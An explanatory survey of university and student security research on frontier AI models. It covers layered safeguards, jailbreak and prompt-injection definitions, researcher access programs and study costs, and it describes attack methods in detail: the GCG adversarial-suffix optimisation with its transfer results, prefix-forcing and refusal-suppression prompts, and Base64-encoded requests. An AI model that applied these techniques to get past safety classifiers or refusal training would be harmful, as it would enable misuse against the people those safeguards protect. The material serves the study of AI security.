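# Academic and student security research on frontier AI models

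## Who does this research and what they test

University security groups, often with students doing much of the work, look for ways around the safeguards that companies put in place to stop people from misusing AI models. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell as chatbots and through an API (an interface that lets other programs send a model requests). The researchers do not own these models and can rarely inspect them. They report what they find to the company, publish it, or do both.

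Security researchers have treated ordinary software this way for decades. A bug in a program usually sits in some line of code, and a patch removes it, but nobody can point to such a line in a language model, and the companies do not promise a complete repair. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI writes that some reusable attacks will likely exist for any model built on deep learning, and that it tries to make them hard to discover. Anthropic takes much the same view in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company therefore learns little from a university paper just because it breaks a safeguard one more time. The paper's value depends more on how much effort the attack took, how much it unlocked, and whether anyone acted on it.

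### How a company protects a model

Companies use several layers of safeguards because each one misses some attacks. Security specialists call this defence in depth, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major labs and academic researchers as converging on it.

Refusal training changes the model itself. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated ones more likely, including refusals of requests that the company forbids. Developers then add adversarial training: they construct attacks and train the model to handle those too. The catch, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the International AI Safety Report, is that developers need concrete examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers and developers take turns. The gains can still be large. On a fixed set of cybersecurity attacks, GPT-6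 Astra refused 91.5% where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. (OpenAI ran these tests on the bare model, without the other layers, and used attacks designed to beat older models, so the predecessor looks worse here than in everyday use.)

A safety classifier is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those requests are harmless because Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of benign and low-risk requests, which it calls the safety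 margin and can widen or narrow.

Usage monitoring covers many requests over time, so it can reveal a forbidden task that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces, even if no piece trips a classifier. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days partly for this reason.

When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, make the model refuse more for that user, or ban the account. Vetted users can get fewer restrictions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but approved cyberdefenders get Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. An outside tester's results therefore apply to a particular configuration and may not hold for another. Account rules also affect researchers, since somebody who sends a thousand jailbreak attempts looks like an attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that such enforcement can hinder safety research,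 which is why some researchers ask for a safe harbor, a promise that good-faith testing will not bring a lawsuit or a ban.

Suppose a student pastes the code of a course project into a system like OpenAI's and asks why its login page accepts any password. The fast classifier flags the topic as cybersecurity. The main model explains the fault, and the reasoning model checks the explanation, classes it as ordinary defensive work and lets it through. The student's account is unaffected. If the student then asks for a program that uses the same fault to break into other people's sites, refusal training should make the main model decline. If the main model answers anyway, the reasoning model should block the answer, and repeated requests like this could put the account under review.

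### What counts as a successful attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. People disagree about what counts. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had broken Fable 5, and SecurityWeek reported that the model's answers covered cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told the outlet that the post showed no jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help toward high-risk activities. Pliny may well have had several jailbreaks under the plain definition, but had none under Anthropic's stricter one.

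A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Companies worry about these most because a serious harmful project takes many answers, and a one-off jailbreak gives only one.

Prompt injection has a different victim. Here an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. A cooking site might carry invisible text telling any AI assistant to recommend one brand of olive oil; the user who asked for a recipe has done nothing wrong and sees nothing odd. (OpenAI also uses the term for users who try to override a developer's instructions.)

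Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that an attack gets the model to answer, as judged by a stated grader (a person or another model). For prompt injection, they count the attempts that redirect the model.

These rates depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of single-query attacks. Gray Swan, a red-teaming company that Carnegie Mellon researchers founded, tested the same model with 1,810 curated attacks and measured a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979^15). Differences between the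 two sets of attacks presumably account for the rest of the gap.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used a cruder measure, which is how long its testers take to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies compares two models released six months apart. Testers broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours. The team had still broken every model it tried. Davies credits targeted company investment for most of the improvement, and the protection is uneven as a result. One model took around five hours to break on a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A paper that reports a quick jailbreak on a lightly guarded topic may therefore provide very little evidence about heavily guarded ones.

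### The outside testers

Six kinds of people test these models from outside. The arrangements vary, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Tester | Access | Pay | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| University security groups | Mostly what any customer gets | Salaries and grants, sometimes free credits from the company | High |
| Students and trainees | Same, through a supervisor or training program | Stipends, prizes, or nothing | High, though a supervisor or program may set the timing |
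| Nonprofit testers | Customer access, or early access by agreement | Donations and grants, some company fees | High for their own projects, lower after early access |
| Government institutes | Often early and deeper, by agreement | Public money | Partial |
| Hobbyists | Ordinary accounts | Nothing, or a reward for a reported flaw | High, unless a reward program imposes secrecy |
| Contractors | Early, with extra information | The company | The company largely decides |

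Researchers' level of access affects what they can learn about a model's safeguards. Four private red-teaming organizations attacked GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI let them see at which stage the safeguards had blocked each attempt. A university group with black-box access, which can only send inputs and see outputs, has to guess which layer produced a refusal. OpenAI writes that the extra visibility let its testers probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would.

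More hours of testing do not necessarily make up for this. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. It produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, while the UK institute made progress toward one in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window.

A university group can publish its method, its grader and its failures, so other people can rerun the experiment. OpenAI reports that its four contractors found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, but the public has only the company's summary of how thoroughly they tested. Under coordinated disclosure, a university group customarily reports its findings to the company privately, then publishes them after an agreed time for repair. The same person can also work in several of these categories. A doctoral student can publish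 a jailbreak in the spring, win a prize in a company's competition over the summer and join a red-teaming contractor in the autumn, with different rules about what they may say each time.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Academic work on attacking language models grew largely out of work on image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues showed that a change too small to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many of these pictures also fooled networks other than the one attacked. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker develop an attack on a model they can inspect and use it against one whose internals are hidden.

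Researchers proposed many defenses, and other researchers broke most of them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley to test nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and a seventh partially. This led researchers to routinely test defenses against attackers who know how they work, and university groups later did the same for chatbots.

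The image methods were hard to apply to text at first, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave everyone a public target. In 2023, a group in Saarbrücken, Germany, planted text that could take control of an AI assistant that read it. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley proposed explanations for why safety training fails. Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon and colleagues computed strings of near-gibberish on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and study, and found that the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots. Researchers had seen this kind of transfer between models ten years earlier.

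### Judging whether a finding changed anything

Companies seldom explain in public why they altered a safeguard, so the evidence that a university finding influenced one comes in several strengths. From strongest to weakest:

1. The company says that the finding caused a change.
2. Someone observes a change after a private report.
3. The company adopts the researchers' method or benchmark.
4. The company only cites the work.

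Davies recounts finding and reporting attacks, then working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. The tester's own account is good evidence, but a company statement naming the finding and the repair would be better. Adoption of a benchmark is easier to verify, because companies publish their test results. For instance, OpenAI built one of its tests for Astra on the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark. Adoption shows that researchers changed how a company measures its model, but the company may or may not change a safeguard as a result.

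When a company makes a change after a researcher reports a flaw, the report may not be the reason. The company may have found the flaw itself, or contractors, hobbyists or other universities may have reported it too. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and the automated searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI's searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks, and it put mitigations in place for them. A student who had reported one of those jailbreaks that same week would have seen it stop working and could reasonably have taken the credit.

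A new model can also fix an old vulnerability incidentally. In one of OpenAI's sets of biological attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it still refused about 95% of those attacks. An attack can therefore stop working even if no one at the company has seen it. Alternatively, the company may have widened its safety margin, which blocks the reported attack along with many harmless requests.

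Researchers can partly check whether a report led a company to block an attack by also testing similar attacks that nobody has reported. If they all stop working on the same day, the report was probably not the reason. If only the reported attack fails, the report is much more likely to have had an influence, though a second person's report could still explain it. This check requires researchers to withhold a working attack from the company for a time.

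A security finding can also be influential without having much merit. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the order was based on a report of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It judged that other widely available models could do the same. If Anthropic was right on both counts, a finding it considered minor kept its two strongest models offline until July 1.

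## What access university researchers get

Most university groups test frontier models as ordinary customers, paying the listed price and accepting the usual terms. A few get deeper access, usually by contract or because they already work with someone at the developer.

### From the chat window to the weights

A student with a chat account can find a jailbreak and show that an ordinary user could have found it too. But chat apps are poorly suited to measurement, because the company adds its own instructions to each conversation and can change them without notice. With Anthropic's Fable models, a flagged request also moves the conversation to a weaker Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it stays there until the user switches back, so a student who misses the notice could keep testing the wrong model.

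An API suits experiments much better, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to one. A researcher can choose a model by its exact name and have a program send it thousands of requests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields direct evidence about the specific system and makes repeated queries easy. The API also often lets a researcher distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. By default, a blocked Fable request returns a stop reason instead of an Opus answer, and OpenAI has a separate error code for some blocked cybersecurity requests. Neither shows how close the request came to passing.

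A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long, and computes a probability for every candidate before choosing each one. These probabilities can show that an attack is getting closer to working even when the model still refuses. If one version of an attack gives the model a 0.1% chance of opening its answer with "Sure" and a reworded version gives 2%, the model will almost always refuse both, but an attacker who sees the probabilities knows which wording to build on. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) class this as grey-box access, a limited view of the model's inner workings. OpenAI's API has returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens on some older models, while Anthropic's has not. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see the probabilities for every candidate token.

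Fine-tuning means training a model further on one's own examples. It can show whether a model still has a dangerous ability that it refuses to use, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Researchers are losing this level of access. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a comparison of seven companies, listed OpenAI as offering a public fine-tuning API. By November 2026, according to the price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company had closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users could fine-tune only deprecated GPT-4.1 models. Anthropic does not sell fine-tuning through its own API. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service has a preview, but Anthropic's research credits do not cover it.

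Many current models reason in text before they answer. That text could show a researcher whether a model noticed that a request was harmful and answered anyway, or never noticed, and the two failures probably need different fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally shown customers only a summary. On the Fable models, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, without passing them to another model. One motive is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Open-weight reasoning models show their full reasoning text, though that text may not reflect what caused the answer. Casper and colleagues note that the explanations language models give when asked about their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

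A version without safeguards would let researchers measure what each layer contributes. Suppose a classifier blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses seven more and answers three. Outside researchers can't tell whether the model would have refused those 90 anyway, so the classifier may be preventing nearly all of the harmful answers or almost none. Anthropic does run its models this way, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* reports hacking scores for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", but it reserves nonpublic models for what it describes as a very limited number of testing partnerships before release.

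With the full weights, a researcher can do all of this at once, and can keep a copy so that the experiment can still be run in ten years. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI published the weights of their frontier models, while Google and xAI had published only those of less capable models. OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models that August. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Studying open-weight models does not reveal how OpenAI's classifiers or Anthropic's account rules work, because those are separate systems. Anthropic has given one outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. This shows that a company can grant such access, but doctoral students cannot apply for it.

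### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues, a mostly academic group centered at MIT, argue that an audit with black-box access alone cannot be rigorous. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers search where they expect trouble. Their queries can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that the model has no failures. A company that knows the test questions can also correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

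White-box access gives the tester gradients, which show how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, so a program can compute an attack instead of guessing at one. Zou and colleagues computed attack strings this way and transferred them to commercial chatbots in 2023. The tester can also attack the model's internal representations directly. A model that withstands this gives stronger assurance than one that has only withstood a list of prompts.

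Their example of how this could give evidence of safety concerns flattery. An auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to read the user's politics from the model's internal state. If it cannot, the model probably has nothing to pander to. (A failed classifier may also just be a weak classifier, and the authors describe such methods as imperfect.)

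"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors who know what the company has already tried can spend their time on other tests.

The argument for deeper access is much stronger for proving safety than for breaking safeguards. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. The UK AI Security Institute later found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers using only information about whether each attempt had been flagged, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. A university group that wants to show that a safeguard fails may therefore need only API access and time. Casper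 and colleagues also survey techniques rather than report a trial in which two teams audit the same commercial model with different access, so their paper does not show how many more flaws the team with greater access would find.

Companies give several reasons for withholding more. The weights are valuable, and anyone who steals them gets the model without its classifiers or account rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, while researchers reply that it hampers independent evaluation and reproducibility. Anthropic excludes nonpublic models from its researcher program, citing the need to sustain a free program that gets thousands of applications a month.

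The risk of misuse is a good argument against publishing weights but a weaker one against supervised inspection, for which Casper and colleagues offer three arrangements. A company could run a researcher's white-box computations on its own servers, so that the weights never leave. It could host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300. Or it could bind auditors by contract, as firms do with financial auditors. Casper and colleagues admit that the server arrangement is unfinished, because a researcher might reconstruct parameters from seemingly harmless outputs. They also suspect that companies resist deeper access partly because it could expose poor risk management and bring embarrassment or legal liability. All three arrangements would burden the company, which has little reason to accept them without a legal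 requirement.

### Free credits and what they permit

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits for its public models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and the credits expire after a year. It encourages applications from early-stage researchers and those with little money. The suggested topics include misuse and red teaming, so adversarial testing is within the program's purpose, but participants must still follow the ordinary usage policies. They can appeal after receiving a warning or losing access. One version of the application page also lists robustness to adversarial inputs and how models work mechanistically. The second topic is an odd fit because the credits buy only model outputs. Another version of the page, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, omits both topics.

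Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes an equivalent program that also usually gives $1,000, with more in rare cases. It funds AI safety and alignment work. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and does not notify applicants it rejects. The company calls jailbreak research crucial but does not exempt it from the Usage Policy. Its enforcement team acts whenever the share of an organization's prompts that violate the policy crosses a threshold.

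Jailbreak researchers can apply to Anthropic's bug bounty. If they already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee, that employee can instead request an exemption and have their account labeled. The exemption probably works well for people at a few well-connected universities, but a student elsewhere has to find a collaborator at Anthropic first. Researchers who depend on an employee's goodwill may also hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass the company.

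The bigger programs serve science in general. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits applications to selected research-intensive institutions and lets each approved researcher invite four collaborators. Axios compares the package to a year of ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month. That total of $2,400 is more than twice the maximum credit grant, but the package covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, while jailbreak studies mostly need API calls. Computer scientists qualify, but Axios notes that the program is not aimed at people who study AI itself and does not address their requests for weights and training data.

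Anthropic's AI for Science program offered selected researchers up to $20,000 a month in credits after a biosecurity review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. The monthly maximum is 20 times the size of an ordinary safety grant. Participants get no exemption from Anthropic's Usage Policy either. The Future of Life Institute found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI as of July 2025.

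OpenAI and Anthropic both help university groups pay for adversarial tests, but neither company's funding comes with permission to break the rules that such tests usually break.

### Newer restrictions

Since June 2026, the strongest models have been harder to study for security purposes, even at full price. Flagged Fable requests about offensive cybersecurity, such as building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. Using a lower-tier model does not entirely avoid the problem, because requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 for exploit generation and penetration testing also go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers check files and search results as well as typed messages, so a group that loads a dataset of malicious text can trigger a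 block by asking an innocent question about it. Anthropic accepts such false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

These substitutions are visible to the user, but when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it also weakened the model's answers on frontier AI development without telling the user. The company had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Safety researchers could not tell whether their own projects were affected. A group comparing two defenses, for instance, might have blamed the worse result on the defense when the model had written worse code. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives a plausible reason for the secrecy, which is that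 many automated jailbreaks improve by learning which attempts get blocked, and a silent restriction hides that information. However, the secrecy also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes.

Researchers and developers protested within hours, and Anthropic made the restriction visible almost at once. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. This is good evidence that outsiders, including academics, changed what a company did. However, they were complaining about a disclosed policy, which they would have struggled to discover with black-box access alone.

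Researchers who need fewer refusals for security work can apply for vetted access. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the check includes a government ID. Approved individuals get the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says the higher tier, Daybreak Red, is open only to approved business and enterprise organizations.

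Anthropic offers three tiers of access. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access. This tier covers work such as analyzing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Universities apply as organizations and can in principle get a higher tier, but the middle tier's evidence requirements describe in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams, and an academic lab does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Even Defense Access has conditions that are awkward for a student project. For example, from December 15, 2026, it no longer allows long-lived API keys, the passwords that most research scripts use.

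Companies that vet users argue that the same skills serve attackers and defenders, so access should grow with trust. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) makes roughly this argument. The approach is reasonable for research on other software, such as a hospital's, but it does little for researchers who want to find flaws in the model itself. Daybreak covers only systems that the user owns or has explicit authorization to test, and Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies in full. A verified group could still learn something useful by running the same legitimate task with Daybreak on and off and counting how often the ordinary safeguards interfere.

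Research on these models is also hard to replicate because companies retire and change them. OpenAI will remove one of its cybersecurity models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from the API on February 1, 2027, and customers lose their fine-tuned models when OpenAI retires the base model. After that, nobody outside the company can rerun the published experiments. A model can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, so an attack success rate from July describes a product that no longer exists. The time it takes to get a grant adds to the problem. A group that applied to OpenAI in September to study GPT-6 Astra might have received its credits in October, a month before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

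A researcher's location can affect access as much as their research topic. OpenAI offers credits to researchers in countries its API supports, Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and Anthropic gives no API access where Claude is officially unavailable. AI for Science excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Under the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Most of these rules are based on location, but the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline was based on nationality, so it would have covered a foreign doctoral student in an American lab.

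### How far $1,000 goes

The cost of a jailbreak study is the number of harmful requests, times the attempts at each, times the price of one attempt:

cost = requests × attempts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A modest study might make 20 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests, or 4,000 attempts in all. Suppose each attempt uses 1,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, including reasoning that the customer pays for but does not see in full. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With either model, an attempt would cost 6.8 cents ($0.008 for input and $0.060 for output), and the study would cost $272. The other prices below come from OpenAI's list, Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI help page.

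| Model under attack | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 4,000 attempts | Attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $272 | 14,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $136 | 29,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $68 | 58,800 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $34 | 118,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3.40 | 1,180,000 |

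A real study also needs a model to write the attacks and grade the answers. If GPT-6.2 Sol does both, writing the attacks (3,000 tokens in and 500 out for each) adds $44, and grading the answers (2,000 in and 200 out for each) adds $24. That brings the total for testing a flagship model to $340, so the grant covers almost three such studies. If the attack succeeds on 20 of the 200 requests, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many requests and costs $1,360, which is more than the grant.

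A conversation costs far more than a single message because the researcher pays for the earlier turns again with each new one. Ten turns of the same size, with 500 tokens of visible answer carried forward from each, use 77,500 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At flagship prices, this costs $1.22 per conversation, or $4,880 for 4,000 of them. Caching the repeated text would save about a third. Anthropic and OpenAI also halve prices for bulk requests that don't need an immediate answer, but this does not suit an attack that uses each reply to write the next attempt.

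Anthropic also charges for Fable requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer begins, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A blocked request with 1,000 input tokens costs 0.8 cents. Cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point are free.

A $1,000 grant is useful for a first paper on single-message jailbreaks, but it is tiny compared with what the companies spend. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used for one portion of its automated red teaming of Astra would cost $400,000, or 400 grants. A student on Anthropic's credits may not get to spend the full $1,000, because if all 200 requests ask for things that the Usage Policy forbids, all 4,000 attempts could count toward the account's violation rate.

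## Finding jailbreaks without seeing inside the model

University groups have found jailbreaks in closed models in two main ways. Some compute an attack on open-weight models and then try it on a commercial chatbot. Others send the chatbot requests and use its replies to decide what to try next. The best-known results of both kinds date from 2023. The companies have since replaced the models involved, so the success rates are out of date, but researchers still build on the methods.

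### Computing an attack on open models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues looked for a short suffix that a user could add to almost any harmful request to make a model answer it. The team came from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI.

A program can only search for such a string if it can measure progress. A harmful request has many possible harmful answers, so the team aimed only for a compliant opening, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the task, because a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. Aiming for "Sure" alone would have been risky, since a suffix could produce that word by changing the subject to something harmless.

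Write s for the suffix, x_i for a harmful request, y_i for its compliant opening, and p_m for the probabilities that open model m computes. The program looks for the suffix that minimizes

loss(s) = − Σ_m Σ_i log p_m(y_i | x_i, s)

The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A request adds 6.9 to the loss if the model gives its opening a 0.1% chance, but only 0.7 if the chance is 50%. Summing the loss over requests and models favors a suffix that works on many requests and does not depend on one model's quirks.

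The search is awkward because an attacker can only swap whole tokens. The team's method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to estimate which swaps would lower the loss. In each round, it shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each of 20 positions in the suffix. It then picks 512 swaps at random from these lists, runs the model on each one and keeps the best. After 500 rounds, it has tested about 256,000 candidates. An older method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance each round and tried swaps only there. This small difference gave GCG an 88% success rate, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, when the task was to make the open model Vicuna produce an exact harmful string.

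The attack doesn't require gradients from the commercial model. The finished suffix is text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, and it will work if the chatbot reacts to it roughly as the open models did. Zou and colleagues had some reason to expect that it would, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and image researchers had found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its imitators. That would explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable, but the suffixes also worked on Google's PaLM 2 and an early version of Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may share weaknesses.

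They tried suffixes computed on Vicuna, and on Vicuna and the related Guanaco models together, against 388 harmful requests:

| Target | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column assumes that the attacker keeps trying suffixes until one works. PaLM 2's numbers are a little inflated relative to the others, because the team checked eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any complied. Suffixes tuned for too long became specialized to the open models and transferred less well.

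One author also reworded by hand the requests that the suffixes had failed on with GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each. The model then answered nearly all of them.

### What the companies did about the suffixes

The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, apparently at short notice. The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) reported that the team disclosed its methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same week the story ran, and that the companies could block specific suffixes but not all suffixes of this kind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic blocked the published ones. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor on the team, then sent a reporter new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard. "There's no way that we know of to patch this," he said, as quoted in TechRadar's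 *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares*.

The change was tiny, but a change observed after a private report is the second-strongest kind of evidence for influence. This one is also easier than usual to attribute to the report, because nobody else was likely to have reported the same near-gibberish.

Later tests give some idea of whether OpenAI fixed the broader weakness. An updated version of *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna suffixes on newer models. The suffixes worked 4% of the time on a GPT-4 version from January 2024, and never on two Claude models. The two teams used different requests and graders, so the drop from 34.5% on the original GPT-4 is only approximate. But the suffixes still worked 57% of the time on a GPT-3.5 version from November 2023. If OpenAI had a general defense by then,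 it had not put it into its cheaper model. GPT-4 may have improved for reasons unrelated to the report.

The paper clearly influenced other researchers, who compared their own attacks with GCG and built defenses against it. They also adopted AdvBench, the team's collection of harmful requests. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to several copies of a request and compares the answers, cut it to 5%.

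Somesh Jha, a security researcher at Wisconsin and Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Researchers poke holes in safety controls of ChatGPT and other chatbots*. His prediction partly came true when companies later put classifiers around their models, but this is weaker evidence than anything on the scale.

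### Why refusal training misses some requests

Around the same time, three Berkeley researchers proposed two reasons why jailbreaks written by ordinary users worked (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023).

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that sets these goals against each other, for example by including a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin. The model follows that instruction because training penalized refusing harmless ones, and after that opening a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation. The attacker gets the same compliant opening that GCG produces through computation, but just by asking for it.

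The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some kinds of input, such as encoded text, that it has never learned to refuse.

The researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests, mostly from the companies' own red teaming. They then tried the three best methods on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. They labeled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

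Some of the most useful tests changed only one part of an attack. Asking GPT-4 to start with an agreeable opening worked on 22% of the requests, while asking it to start with a plain greeting worked on 6%. Forbidding common refusal phrases worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. These results support the idea of competing objectives, but the samples are small, since 22% is only seven requests and 6% is two.

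To test mismatched generalization, the researchers wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that mostly could not read the encoding.

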